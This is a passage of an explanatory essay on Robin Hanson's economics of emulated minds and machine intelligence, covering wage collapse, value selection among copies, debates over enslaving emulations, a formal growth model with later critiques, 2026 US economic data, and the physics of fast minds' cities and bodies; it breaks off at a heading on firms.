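Hanson expects wages to make up a larger share of world income than they do now. That doesn't make the workers rich, because most of a copy's pay goes to lenders and to the firms that supply its hardware and energy.

Humans who depend on wages do much worse than the copies, because humans cost more to keep alive. Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, called it a "very robust prediction" that human wages would fall to the cost of the competing machines. A human lawyer who needs 20,000 dollars for food and housing can't live on a wage of 10,100. But a vast supply of cheap workers makes land, buildings and companies more valuable. A person who used to receive 60,000 dollars in wages and 5,000 in dividends is better off with no wage once the dividends have grown more than thirteenfold. A neighbour who had the same job but owns no shares is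 left with no income, however much the economy grows.

The loans in the 1994 essay are one way for the gains to reach humans. If people own shares in the firms that lend to copies, they receive part of every copy's wage. This requires copies to repay, and Hanson suggested that lenders could refuse anyone whose clan includes a deliberate defaulter. People must also own a mixture of assets before the change comes. He proposed letting them trade a fraction of their future wages for shares in mutual funds, but feared that many wouldn't bother and would later demand that politicians fix the mistake. In that case he would rather tax copies than ban them, though he noted that this tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich, if one counts each copy separately.

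Caplan summed up the outcome on Econlib as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". The economist Julian Simon argued that larger populations make people richer, while Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population growth pushes wages down to subsistence. ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan’s Case For Socialism* replied that this means plenty for capital and subsistence for labour. That is the better description, since a human without assets gets none of the plenty. Hughes made a similar point when he asked Hanson to consider the billions of people who live on a few dollars a day. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* describes the same danger from any AI that can replace humans in every task, whether or not it is an emulation, if production needs scarce inputs that can't be expanded quickly. More and more workers then share the same inputs, so each adds less output.

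Even humans with assets need their property to stay safe. In a review on Econlib, Caplan pointed out that fast emulations would live through many generations in one human year. He calculated that if each generation had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing humans' wealth, the chance of a seizure within a year would be around 40 percent. This assumes about 100 generations, each with an independent risk. If the risk comes mainly from how the legal system is set up at the start, a hundred peaceful generations would be evidence of safety, and the yearly figure would be much lower. But Hanson can't simply assume this lower risk, because he also argues that fast minds have time to change a great deal.

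### Which minds multiply

As pay falls, more of the workers are copies of people willing to work for less. When pay reaches 15,000 dollars, the lawyer who wants 30,000 no longer agrees to be copied, but the one content with 12,000 still does. If the second lawyer's clan doubles ten more times, it will be about a thousand times larger, while the first lawyer's clan will not have grown. The typical lawyer will then have different values, even though neither original lawyer changed her mind. Hanson expects lenders to speed up this shift by looking for capable people with extreme and pliable values, who are the most likely to repay.

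Evolution works on human values too, but slowly. The Hutterites, a North American religious group, averaged nine children per family for a century. Hanson notes that such minorities could eventually dominate the population, but this would take many generations, and the human world changes too quickly for it to happen soon. Selection among copies could be much faster, because a copy needs no childhood, inherits its original's values exactly, and can agree to be copied again as soon as it finds a lender.

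Hanson expects selection to favour the values that give a clan the highest long-term return on its investments, including leisure, rather than the most enjoyment of being copied. A clan that makes copies whether or not they are profitable will be numerous for a while and then run out of money, while one that copies too little will own a shrinking share of total wealth. Rest that makes a lawyer work better will survive, but a hobby that doesn't may disappear. He thinks the wish to have children will be among the hardest desires to change, although raising a child would be a poor investment when anyone can copy a trained adult.

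Attitudes to ending would also change. Suppose a copy costs 10,000 dollars and has a one-in-ten chance of earning 200,000. If it fails, it loses its hardware and ends. Such gambles pay 20,000 on average, so a clan that accepts many of them grows rich. A clan will refuse them if it regards each failure as a death. Hanson expects the view that ending is no worse than forgetting a drunken party to spread, because clans that hold it will accept the gambles. In the 2012 talk he described a plumber who splits into 1,000 copies every morning. Each does a two-hour job, and then all but one of them end. The survivor has the rest of the day free and remembers a life of short working days, though the copies together spend almost all their time on plumbing.

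### What competition might remove

The philosopher Nick Bostrom cites Hanson's essay for the economics and agrees that unrestricted copying would push average income close to subsistence, perhaps almost at once. But he draws a darker conclusion than Hanson, and asks what would happen to the things people value if those things stopped being useful for survival.

In one of his scenarios, engineers learn to separate the parts of a mind and connect them to parts of other minds. An emulation can then buy arithmetic from one company, hire a language module from another, and pay a service to make its personal decisions. Emulations that prefer to do their own thinking are less efficient, and rivals gradually replace them. The result might be a rich and complex society with nobody conscious in it. In the other scenario, the workers stay conscious but do only repetitive, high-intensity work, because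 humour, love, art and sport no longer help anyone compete.

Bostrom gives three reasons not to count on showing off to preserve play and art. Much display in nature, such as the peacock's tail, exists to attract mates, which copied minds don't need in order to reproduce. An auditor could inspect a mind directly and certify its abilities with less effort than any display would take. And many displays, such as gang violence, aren't worth preserving.

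Bostrom uses the two scenarios to undermine the belief that evolution can be trusted to lead somewhere good. A plausible mechanism is enough for that, and he doesn't predict either scenario. He also doesn't think it would help to prevent ruthlessly competitive minds from arising, since some people alive today would copy themselves freely and give up leisure to get ahead if they could. A society could instead tax such minds and subsidise the others. But a single country that did so would fall behind its rivals, so Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could make the policy last. He recognises that a singleton might also make an oppressive regime permanent.

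Hanson's scenario doesn't include separated minds, because he wrote in 1994 that his upload era would end once engineers could take minds apart. The scenario of endless work is much closer to his, because he also expects selection to remove unprofitable luxuries. He and Bostrom disagree more about how bad the result would be than about what competition would do.

Hanson thinks these lives would be worth living. An emulation on subsistence wages needn't go hungry, fall ill or live in squalor, and could spend its free time in beautiful virtual surroundings. He told Hughes that creating someone with a life worth living is good, and said he was grateful to the people who created him. By that standard, a law that raises wages by keeping trillions of copies from being made also prevents a great deal of good, although he added that this need not settle the matter. Hughes thinks nobody has a duty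 to bring people into existence, so he doesn't count the uncreated copies as a loss.

The copies' own approval of their lives is weaker evidence than it looks, because the copying process multiplies minds that regard a hard life as worth having. Most copies would say they were glad to exist even if conditions were grim. Hanson could fairly reply that evolution also gave humans their attachment to life, and few people dismiss their own contentment for that reason. He also notes that nearly all animals and most humans in history lived near subsistence. Caplan doubts that this would comfort a middle-class parent whose child was about to live that way. *Superintelligence 18*, a discussion of Bostrom's later work, quotes Hanson as telling readers who would still disown such descendants that "I cannot confidently say you are wrong".

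### Whether owners would enslave the copies

So far the lawyer has agreed to be copied, but Caplan (2016) argues that most emulations would have no such choice. He reasons that neither most people nor the law would regard them as human. Humans would decide at the start whom to copy and under what conditions, and would choose docile people, whose copies would be unlikely to rebel. Employers who treat free workers well do so partly because they don't know how much each worker can do. With emulations, they could find out by running a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives, then threaten every other copy with terrible pain for doing less. Caplan doesn't find this horrifying, because he doubts that emulations would be conscious.

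In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson explains his reply that low wages leave little profit in slavery. If an emulation costs 10 dollars a year to run and free ones earn 100, an owner who steals a copy gains 90 dollars a year. If free ones earn 11, the owner gains only one dollar, before paying for guards. He quotes Paul Krugman's account of Russian serfdom, which took hold in the sixteenth century after gunpowder helped Russia open up the steppe. Land became plentiful and labour scarce, so landowners bound peasants to the land to avoid paying them more. In crowded western Europe, where wages were already low, serfdom had withered away by 1300. Hanson concludes that a high minimum wage for emulations might increase slavery, because it would reward people for running hidden copies.

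This reply works best once wages have fallen. Early on, when a lawyer still earns 100,000 dollars a year and a copy costs 10,000 to run, a slave owner could make 90,000 a year from each copy. The temptation is therefore greatest while the legal status of emulations is still unsettled, and owners who had grown rich by then might have the influence to keep slavery legal.

Even when wages are low, slavery could be profitable if fear makes people work harder. Because margins are so thin, a small difference in productivity would decide whether it is. Suppose a free copy produces 10,100 dollars' worth of work a year and costs the same to employ. If threats raised output by 5 percent, slave owners would make about 500 dollars a year on each copy and could undercut every firm that used free workers. If slavery instead lowered output by 5 percent, or supervision cost that much, they would go out of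 business.

Hanson thinks the differences favour freedom. In *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that full control suits simple jobs such as rowing a galley or picking cotton. Workers in complex jobs can easily hold back effort or sabotage their work, so historical owners often gave skilled slaves more freedom and let them keep some of their earnings. He expects most jobs for emulated workers to be complex, and thinks that creditors could usually extract as much from a worker as owners could. He also found that psychologists associate docility with neuroticism, which tends to make people less productive. Caplan's counterexample is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who built the bomb while fearing execution. But Hanson noted in *Caplan Debate Status*, also on Overcoming Bias, that Caplan accepted that Soviet and Nazi slaves were normally unproductive.

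Supervision would be difficult too. Commenting on Caplan's post, McCluskey calculated that if a human owner checked on fast workers once a day, the workers would experience three or four years between checks, about as long as shipowners went without seeing sailors on the longest voyages. Owners could use other emulations as overseers, but would then have to control the overseers.

Hanson's appeal to history is weaker. He wrote that slaves were usually a minority, about 10 percent of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that some of Hanson's statements about slavery were wrong. The 10 percent figure is far too low for the South, where the 1860 census counted nearly four million slaves, about a third of the population. Slavery on that scale lasted for generations in a profitable export industry, so it can't be dismissed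 as a rare mistake.

Caplan wrote on Econlib (2016) that if owners copied the most robot-like people and enslaved them, at least 90 percent of the details in Hanson's book would be wrong. Hanson replied in *My Questions For Bryan*, on Overcoming Bias, that low wages and fast growth don't depend on how docile the workers are. Caplan's rereading of the book showed that the two largely agree on wages. Enslaved lawyers need the same hardware as free ones, and competition between their owners would push fees down just as far. Slavery would even make it unnecessary to assume that some lawyer would accept 12,000 dollars, because owners could force copies to work.

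## Working out growth and incomes with a formal model

The argument about copied lawyers shows which way wages would move, but not how fast the economy would grow or whether total income would rise while wages fell. Hanson studied both questions with the growth model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*.

### The production equation

The model begins with an equation for total output:

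Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

Y is the value of everything the economy produces in a year. The other capital letters stand for what goes into producing it:

- L is labour.
- M is ordinary computers, the kind that help people do their jobs.
- K is all other capital, including factories, roads and education.
- A is the general level of technology. If A rises by 1 percent, the same inputs yield 1 percent more output.

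The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. If α is 0.25, for example, 1 percent more labour raises output by about a quarter of a percent.

Hanson then splits labour into two parts, L = H + U, where H is human labour and U is labour by machines intelligent enough to replace people. Adding them is a strong assumption, because it makes them perfect substitutes, so a firm can swap a unit of one for a unit of the other and lose nothing. Ordinary computers, M, complement labour instead. The equation multiplies M by L, so more computers make each worker more productive.

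Each year people consume part of the output and invest the rest in K or in computers, which cost P per unit whether they are used as M or as U.

In Hanson's example the exponents are 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for ordinary computers. They add up to 0.77, so doubling every input would raise output by only about 70 percent. Hanson assumed these diminishing returns, one of the most important choices in the model, so that growth could settle at a steady rate instead of accelerating forever. Growth theorists often assume that output would at least double.

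### Why machines enter and wages then fall

Under competition the wage equals labour's marginal product, which in this model is αY/L. While there are no machine workers, L is the human workforce, so wages rise in line with output per person.

Firms start to build machine workers once these cost no more than people. Owning a computer costs (I + d)P a year, where P is its price, I is the interest rate and d is the rate at which computer prices fall. The owner gives up interest on the purchase price and loses money as computers get cheaper. Suppose hardware that can do an average worker's job costs 500,000 dollars, the interest rate is 5 percent and computer prices fall at a rate of 35 percent a year. Owning the machine costs about 200,000 dollars a year, so firms don't build one to replace a worker who earns 100,000. Two years later the price has halved, the yearly cost is about 100,000 dollars,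 and firms begin to build machine workers without needing a new invention.

From then on, wages can't stay above (I + d)P. If they did, firms would build more machine workers, which would raise L and lower αY/L. The interest rate is constant when growth is steady, so wages fall as fast as computer prices do. If prices halve every two years, the 100,000-dollar wage falls to about 3,000 dollars after ten years. Interest rates might jump when growth takes off and hold wages up for a while, but only a continuing, rapid rise in rates could stop the fall.

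### The growth rate

When inputs multiply together, their growth rates add, each weighted by its exponent:

g = a + α × (growth of L) + β × (growth of K) + γ × (growth of M)

Here g is the growth rate of output and a is the growth rate of general technology. With a constant interest rate, investors keep K growing as fast as output, at rate g. Falling prices lead them to add computers faster than that, so M grows at g + d. Before machine workers enter, L grows at the rate of the human population, h. Putting these into the equation gives

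g = a + αh + βg + γ(g + d), and therefore g = (a + αh + γd) / (1 − β − γ).

Once machines do most of the work, L consists almost entirely of computers and grows at g + d, just as M does. The weight α then belongs to computers instead of the human population. One formula covers both phases:

g = (a + α'h + γ'd) / (1 − β − γ')

Before the change, α' = α and γ' = γ. After it, α' = 0 and γ' = α + γ.

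Hanson sets a at 1 percent and h at 1.5 percent, and assumes computer prices halve every two years, which makes d about 35 percent.

| Case | α' | γ' | Top of the fraction | Bottom | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before machine workers | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.021 | 0.48 | 4.3% | 16 years |
| After | 0 | 0.27 | 0.104 | 0.23 | 45% | 18 months |
| After, with some human-only jobs | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.087 | 0.28 | 31% | 27 months |

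Growth rises about tenfold because the numerator becomes five times as large and the denominator roughly halves. The numerator grows because labour supply now depends on rapidly improving computers instead of births. The denominator shrinks because the economy can spend its output on more workers, who produce more output, which pays for still more workers.

After the change, the number of machine workers grows at g + d, or about 80 percent a year, and doubles roughly every ten months. Output grows at only 45 percent a year, so output per worker falls. But if humans keep a constant share of all capital, their average income grows almost as fast as output, even though their wages fall towards zero.

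The last row of the table covers services that customers want only from a person, perhaps because being served by a human confers status. Keeping α' at 0.05 slows growth somewhat but reverses the result for wages. If output is unchanged at first, the wage drops by four-fifths, because labour's weight falls from 0.25 to 0.05. It then rises with output per person, at about 30 percent a year, and passes its old level within six years.

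In this simple model, every job becomes automatable at the same time. Hanson also built a version with a continuous range of jobs, ordered by people's advantage over computers, in which computers take over the jobs with the smallest advantage first. The change is smoother but can still be quick. Suppose people's advantage is three times as large in the job three-quarters of the way along the range as in the job a quarter of the way along. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22 percent a year, machines go from doing 25 percent of job types to 75 percent in four years. Wages equal the cost of a computer multiplied by people's advantage in the next job to be automated. They eventually fall almost as fast as computer prices, unless people's advantage grows without limit across the last few jobs.

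Hanson left out new kinds of jobs, which could keep people employed for longer. He called his estimates conservative, but two of his simplifications push growth up. He assumed that firms can build any machine instantly and that machines never wear out.

### When progress depends on experience

So far technology improves at a fixed pace, however fast the economy grows. Hanson also tried a learning-by-doing version, in which people improve technology by using it. General technology rises with all the output the economy has ever produced, to the power φ, and computer prices fall as the total use of computers mounts up, to the power ψ. The growth rate becomes

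g = α'h / (1 − β − φ − γ'/(1 − ψ)).

Hanson chose φ = 0.23 and ψ = 0.89 because these values reproduce the familiar 16-year doubling time. They make the denominator about 0.09. Because 1 − ψ is only 0.11, the formula multiplies γ' by about nine, so even a small shift of work from people to machines removes most of the denominator. If α' falls from 0.25 to 0.241, the denominator drops to about 0.006 and the doubling time to 13 months. With fixed technical progress, the same shift only shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 14. If α' falls to 0.24, the denominator becomes negative, so there is no steady growth rate and growth accelerates without end.

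The learning version can't supply a usable growth rate, because nobody can measure labour's weight in the world economy to three decimal places. It does show that feedback from output to technology could make the change far more abrupt than the 45 percent figure implies. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a similar result with data in place of experience. Data let firms automate more tasks, and capital lets them produce more. Either one alone gives finite growth, but together they can make output infinite in finite time. No real economy could do that, so any model with this result leaves out whatever would eventually slow growth.

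### Why Hanson also expects a doubling time of weeks

Hanson drew a second, much higher estimate from history. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits curves to estimates of world output over two million years. In the fit he prefers, output doubled every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting and every 909 years when they farmed, and industry's own doubling time is 6.3 years. Growth in each new era was about 140 to 250 times as fast as in the one before. If the next era brings a jump of the same size, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

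That range rests on only three jumps, one of which compares the growth of human output with the growth of animal brains. It also depends on the type of curve. A simpler curve fitted the same data almost as well and gave possible doubling times from under three weeks to four years. Hanson tested both on data up to 1900. The simpler curve predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the following century, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred curve predicted only 22-fold.

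Hanson's estimates also changed a lot in a short time. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, put the shift to fast growth about a century and a half away. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* cites an early result from the study of past eras, a doubling time of one to two years starting around 2025, as a reason not to dismiss its own figure of 18 months. By 2000, the doubling time estimated in that study had fallen to weeks. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days, a suitably cautious reading of the evidence.

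Hanson's later blog post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* proposes a mechanism for rapid growth. It argues that factories can already double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, but that extra machines are of little use without extra workers, who take decades to raise. If factories could also make workers, output would be proportional to capital. Economists call this an AK model, after the equation Y = AK. Hanson thinks such an economy could plausibly double every month or so.

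Most of the eighteenfold gap between doubling times of one month and 18 months comes from the assumption about returns. In an AK model, doubling the capital doubles output, whereas in Hanson's 2001 model doubling every input adds only 70 percent. Hanson found that if he raised all three exponents by 20 percent, and lowered a to keep growth before the change about the same, the doubling time afterwards fell below six months. Raising them by 28 percent would bring it to about a month, but the exponents would then add up to almost 0.99, so returns would hardly diminish. The extrapolation from past eras relies on the next jump being as large as earlier ones. It makes no assumption about returns or how machines work, so it can't confirm a result that depends on a particular mechanism.

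Another reason to doubt the one-month figure is that a single machine can repay its cost in weeks while the economy that built it takes much longer to double. *The AI industrial explosion* (2026) estimates that a 30,000-dollar robot working almost around the clock would do about 260,000 dollars' worth of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. But making the robot takes steel, making steel takes mines and power stations, and building those takes machinery and concrete. The paper follows these links through 398 US industries to calculate how fast the whole system could reproduce itself with present methods if robots and computers did all the work. It estimates a doubling time of about a year, or about two years if people also consume a moderate part of the output.

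Poorer copper and zinc ores would lower growth only slightly. Construction time would also have little effect if builders worked around the clock and finished a factory in three to six months, because materials would then lie idle for only two or three months on average. Oil is a bigger problem, since building an economy four times as large would use up most of the reserves, and replacing fossil fuels with solar or nuclear power would slow growth. The calculation leaves out better technology, which would speed growth up. *The industrial explosion* also estimates that robots could double their numbers in about a year with current physical technology, "rather than a month or a decade". These estimates are closer to Hanson's doubling time of 18 months than to his doubling time of weeks.

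Physical production is still far from that point. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*, manufacturers built roughly 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and output was doubling every six months. They also built about 570,000 robotic arms, a more established product whose output was doubling only every eight years.

### Tasks that stay hard to automate

Later economists have changed Hanson's assumptions one by one, with very different results. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), which reviews this work, calls the resulting paths of output "radically assumption-sensitive".

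A model's results depend heavily on how easily one task can substitute for another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose a law firm's output depends equally on drafting contracts and negotiating them, and software makes drafting a hundred times as productive. With an elasticity of one, which Hanson assumes between jobs, the firm's output rises tenfold. With an elasticity of one half, output less than doubles, because it is limited by negotiation, which is no more productive than before.

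Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, assume an elasticity below one. In one of their simulations, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, so the automated share approaches 100 percent without reaching it. Growth stays steady, and workers still receive about two-thirds of all income. Automated goods become so cheap that people spend most of their income on the few things that still need human labour. This is a version of Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of slowly improving industries to take up a growing share of the economy.

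The steady-growth result depends on the assumption that some essential tasks always remain for people. If machines do everything involved in producing goods, the economy becomes an AK model, and its growth rate rises as technology improves. If machines also do all research, output in the model becomes infinite in finite time.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, quantify this idea using US data. They find that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87 percent of the later growth in private-sector productivity would not have happened. These figures depend on what they call a "heroic measurement", in which they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks firms had automated and when.

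In the model's projections, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if AI continues the broad pattern of past automation. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. A blog post, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), objects that even the model's fastest scenario has growth of only 13 percent by 2040. Its author expects at least 30 percent by then, because he thinks automation will come sooner than in the model's scenarios.

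That disagreement is mainly about technology. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, writes that growth will accelerate only after firms have automated the vast majority of these weak links. *The AI industrial explosion* assumes that firms have automated everything, and treats any forecast of slow growth as a forecast that full automation won't happen. Both can be right, because they describe different degrees of automation. Anyone who describes a society of emulations already assumes that machines can do almost any human job, so the slow-growth models are a weaker objection to Hanson than they first appear. They matter much more for an economy of AI agents that can do only some jobs.

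### Whether wages have to fall

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, ask whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. They assume that growing computing power lets machines do ever more complex tasks. If there is no limit, some tasks always remain for people, and wages can rise forever as long as automation doesn't outpace investment. If there is a limit, machines can eventually do every task and wages collapse, no matter how much people save.

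They simulate four cases. In "business as usual", firms automate 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year, and output and wages both grow at about 2 percent. In two others, machines reach full automation after twenty years or after five. Wages collapse before that point, after only about three years in the faster case, and growth eventually reaches 18 percent a year. In the last case, machines quickly take over many tasks but can't do a long tail of others. Wages collapse at first but start to recover around year nine, when investment has made labour scarce again. During the first few years, workers couldn't easily tell whether the collapse was temporary or permanent.

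The 18 percent comes from a simple formula. Each unit of capital produces 0.5 units of output a year. Subtracting 0.1 for wear and 0.04 for people's impatience to consume leaves 0.36, and dividing by 2, which reflects how strongly people prefer a steady standard of living, gives 0.18. Hanson's 45 percent depends heavily on falling computer prices, which this formula doesn't include, so the two numbers don't measure the same thing.

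Korinek and Suh also find that if minerals or other inputs are in fixed supply, growth can end in stagnation with low wages. If society reserves enough jobs for people, such as judge and priest, wages can keep rising even when machines could do every job. This agrees with Hanson's result for human-only jobs.

In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, Trammell (2025) argues that we can't tell from theory alone whether wages would fall. Full automation raises output and lowers labour's share of it, and wages depend on which effect is larger. He distinguishes perfect substitutes, where a robot does exactly what some number of workers do, from imperfect ones, where machines could produce everything alone but people still add something slightly different.

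| If all inputs double, output | Wages with imperfect substitutes | Wages with perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| less than doubles | rise or fall | fall |
| doubles | rise | rise or fall |
| more than doubles | rise | rise |

Hanson's model belongs in the top right, the only case in which wages reliably fall. Trammell answers a common argument for the same conclusion, that nobody would pay a person a decent wage if a robot could do the work for the price of a kilowatt-hour. He points out that a kilowatt-hour that could do that much work would be expensive. Adding robots is like adding people. If tools and factories grow in step with the workforce, each worker is as productive as before. Wages fall when the extra workers make each other less productive, for example because they have to share the same land and minerals.

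Trammell considers constant returns a reasonable approximation for now, since natural resources earn only a small share of income. He adds that the approximation holds only near current conditions. An economy that doubled every 18 months would be about a thousand times as large after fifteen years, and land and minerals would probably matter much more.

Wages can fall even with constant returns if capital comes in different kinds. When robots that work alone improve much faster than the tools that people use, investors move their money from tools to robots, and each worker has less to work with. Hanson's assumption that computers get cheaper much faster than other capital also tends to lower wages. Trammell also disputes the level at which wages settle in Korinek and Suh's simulations, saying that this level depends on an arbitrary mathematical choice. He reports that Korinek agreed in discussion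 that the choice had no particular justification.

### Who owns the capital

In Hanson's model, average human income can grow even as wages vanish. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, examine how unequally that income would be distributed. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone's wealth earned the same return, income would become as unequal as wealth is now.

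They expect it to become more unequal than that. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in housing, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to building robots or data centres. Company shares should gain much more, but 42 percent of Americans own none, and the Gini coefficient for share ownership is probably above 0.9. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

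The gap could then keep widening. In the past, when rich people accumulated capital, they made labour scarcer and so raised wages. That correction disappears when capital can do the work by itself. If one fortune grows by 10 percent a year and another by 8 percent, the ratio between them doubles about every 38 years, so even small differences in saving or returns would eventually concentrate wealth. Trammell and Patel think the rich will keep getting better returns, partly because many of the fastest-growing companies stay private. The share of US corporate capital in private firms rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is using foreign equipment to make their cheap labour more productive.

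The answer here depends on assuming that these differences persist for generations without war, taxes or generosity undoing them. Trammell and Patel regard a global, progressive tax on capital as essentially the only remedy. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) replies that the argument conflates several separate questions, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who actually pays taxes. Hanson's equations don't help with any of this because they treat humans as a single owner.

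### The US economy in late 2026

US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate (Axios, November 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). This matches Hanson's growth rate before machine workers only by coincidence, since his number is for steady growth of the whole world economy and the US figure is an annual rate for a single quarter. But the US figure does fit that phase, since output grew by about 1 percent in the quarter and would have grown by about 12 percent at 45 percent a year. Part of the growth came from business investment in AI, which in Hanson's model could be spending on either kind of computer.

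Productivity shows much the same pattern. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026) reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years.

Labour's share of income is the figure that looks most like the start of the second phase. The International Business Times reported in December 2026, in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...*, that pay and benefits came to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and that 2026 was on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. In Hanson's simplest model, labour's share stays constant until machine workers arrive, but in his version with many jobs, it falls gradually as computers take them over. The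 share could therefore be low even early in the process.

A falling labour share also doesn't mean that wages are falling. With output per hour up 2.1 percent, average hourly pay would have dropped only if labour's share had fallen by more than about one percentage point in a year. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) estimates that the falling share accounted for 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because automation raised output by more than it reduced labour's share of it. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), labour's share falls once AI substitutes for workers fairly easily, but wages fall only if it substitutes for them more easily still.

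These readings show that the United States was not already in Hanson's fast phase, but hardly anyone thought it was. They are little help in choosing between the models, because Hanson, Aghion and colleagues, Korinek and Suh, and Jones and Tonetti all allow for ordinary growth while people still do many essential tasks. Pay in particular occupations would be more informative. For example, if machines had become full substitutes for human translators, translators' pay should fall each year at about the same rate as the cost of running the software.

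## Working out cities, firms, families and politics

After wages and growth, Hanson discusses where emulations live, how firms organise them, whom they trust and how they vote. His evidence gets weaker as he moves through these topics. Some of his conclusions follow from physics and hold for any mind that runs fast enough, while others follow from general economics and hold for any worker that firms can copy. The rest rely on analogy with human behaviour. They depend on emulations acting like the people they were copied from, so we may not have the same reason to accept them for AI agents. In his 2012 talk, Hanson made a similar distinction between conclusions about robots in general and conclusions that apply only to emulations.

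### Distance and body size

Two minds can talk naturally if a signal can reach the other mind and come back within one reaction time, which is about 0.1 seconds at human speed. Light travels 300,000 kilometres a second, so

greatest distance = 300,000 × 0.1 ÷ (2 × speed) = 15,000 kilometres ÷ speed,

where speed is a multiple of human speed. At 1,000 times human speed, this gives Hanson's figure of 15 kilometres.

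A faster mind also needs a body that can move faster. Hanson argues that people's limbs match their reactions, since nobody can move a body part back and forth much more than ten times a second. If limbs move through the air at the same speed, one half as long takes half as long to swing. A mind 260 times as fast as a human's therefore needs a body 1/260 as tall. For a human height of 1.8 metres, that is about 7 millimetres, the height in Hanson's 1994 essay.

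| Speed (human = 1) | Reaction time | Greatest distance for natural talk | Height of a matching body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 seconds | 15,000 km | 1.8 m |
| 16 | 6 milliseconds | 940 km | 11 cm |
| 260 | 0.4 milliseconds | 58 km | 7 mm |
| 1,000 | 0.1 milliseconds | 15 km | 1.8 mm |
| 16 million | 6 nanoseconds | 0.9 m | 0.0001 mm |

These distances agree with the ones Hanson gave in 2012, which were 1,000 kilometres at 16 times human speed, 60 kilometres at 256 times and one metre at 16 million times. They shrink by a third if the signals go through optical fibre, where light is slower. People manage phone calls with longer delays, and if emulations tolerated the equivalent of 0.3 seconds, the 15 kilometres would become 45, but fast minds would still have to live close to the minds they talk to.

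The body sizes are less certain. When animals walk, their legs swing partly like pendulums, and stride time varies with the square root of leg length. By that relationship, a body 260 times as fast would have to be about 68,000 times shorter, or less than 0.03 millimetres tall. Motors can drive a limb faster than it would swing by itself, so Hanson's rule is reasonable for a machine, though it depends on the machine's design.

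In the same essay, these tiny workers glow in air because each uses about 16 watts. This is correct, since a human body shrunk 260 times has about 27 square millimetres of skin and would have to reach roughly 1,500°C to radiate that much power. But the 16-watt figure is for one particular computer design. In the book, Hanson assumes hardware that uses far less energy, so the small bodies need not glow. He also expects only about 20 percent of work to need a body.

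### Cities

Fast minds need to live close together only if they gain from talking to each other, and Hanson uses economics to argue that they do. In *Brain emulation economies* (2015), he reports that doubling a city's population tends to raise output per person by 10 percent and patents per person by 21 percent. It also raises crime per person by 12 percent and the cost of traffic congestion by 34 percent. Cities stop growing when the harms offset the gains. Emulations could avoid most congestion by holding most of their meetings in virtual reality, so Hanson expects nearly all of them to live in a handful of huge, dense cities.

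National borders may also limit how large cities grow. *The Future Of Cities*, a post on Hanson's blog, notes that the largest city holds 53 percent of the urban population in South Korea and 44 percent in Japan. Hanson takes this as weak evidence that such cities would grow further if neighbouring countries let their own business move there. If the best size for an emulation city is large enough, there might be only one, and its council would in effect govern the world, though residents could still threaten to move to a better-run rival.

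But virtual meetings also remove a reason to live in a city. Two emulations running at human speed can meet comfortably from 15,000 kilometres apart, so the argument for dense cities works only if most emulations run fast. Hanson expects them to typically run at about 1,000 times human speed. At that speed, an 18-minute drive across 15 kilometres would feel like twelve days.

The 10 percent figure may not apply to emulation cities either. Part of the advantage of big human cities comes from attracting better workers, whereas an emulation city of any size could copy the best ones. People in big cities also learn from neighbours who know different things, and emulations would learn less from neighbours who are copies of themselves.

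To support his claim that the gains from clustering would continue among emulations, Hanson cites a popular article about the size of Amazon's data centres. Baum agrees that emulation cities might be large for similar reasons, but points out that this doesn't follow from the article. Cheap power and shared cooling can explain a large data centre even if the programs inside never communicate. Hanson's argument from the economics of cities doesn't need the article, but the citation might lead readers to think that somebody had already observed the effect in computers.

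### Firms, teams and short-lived copies

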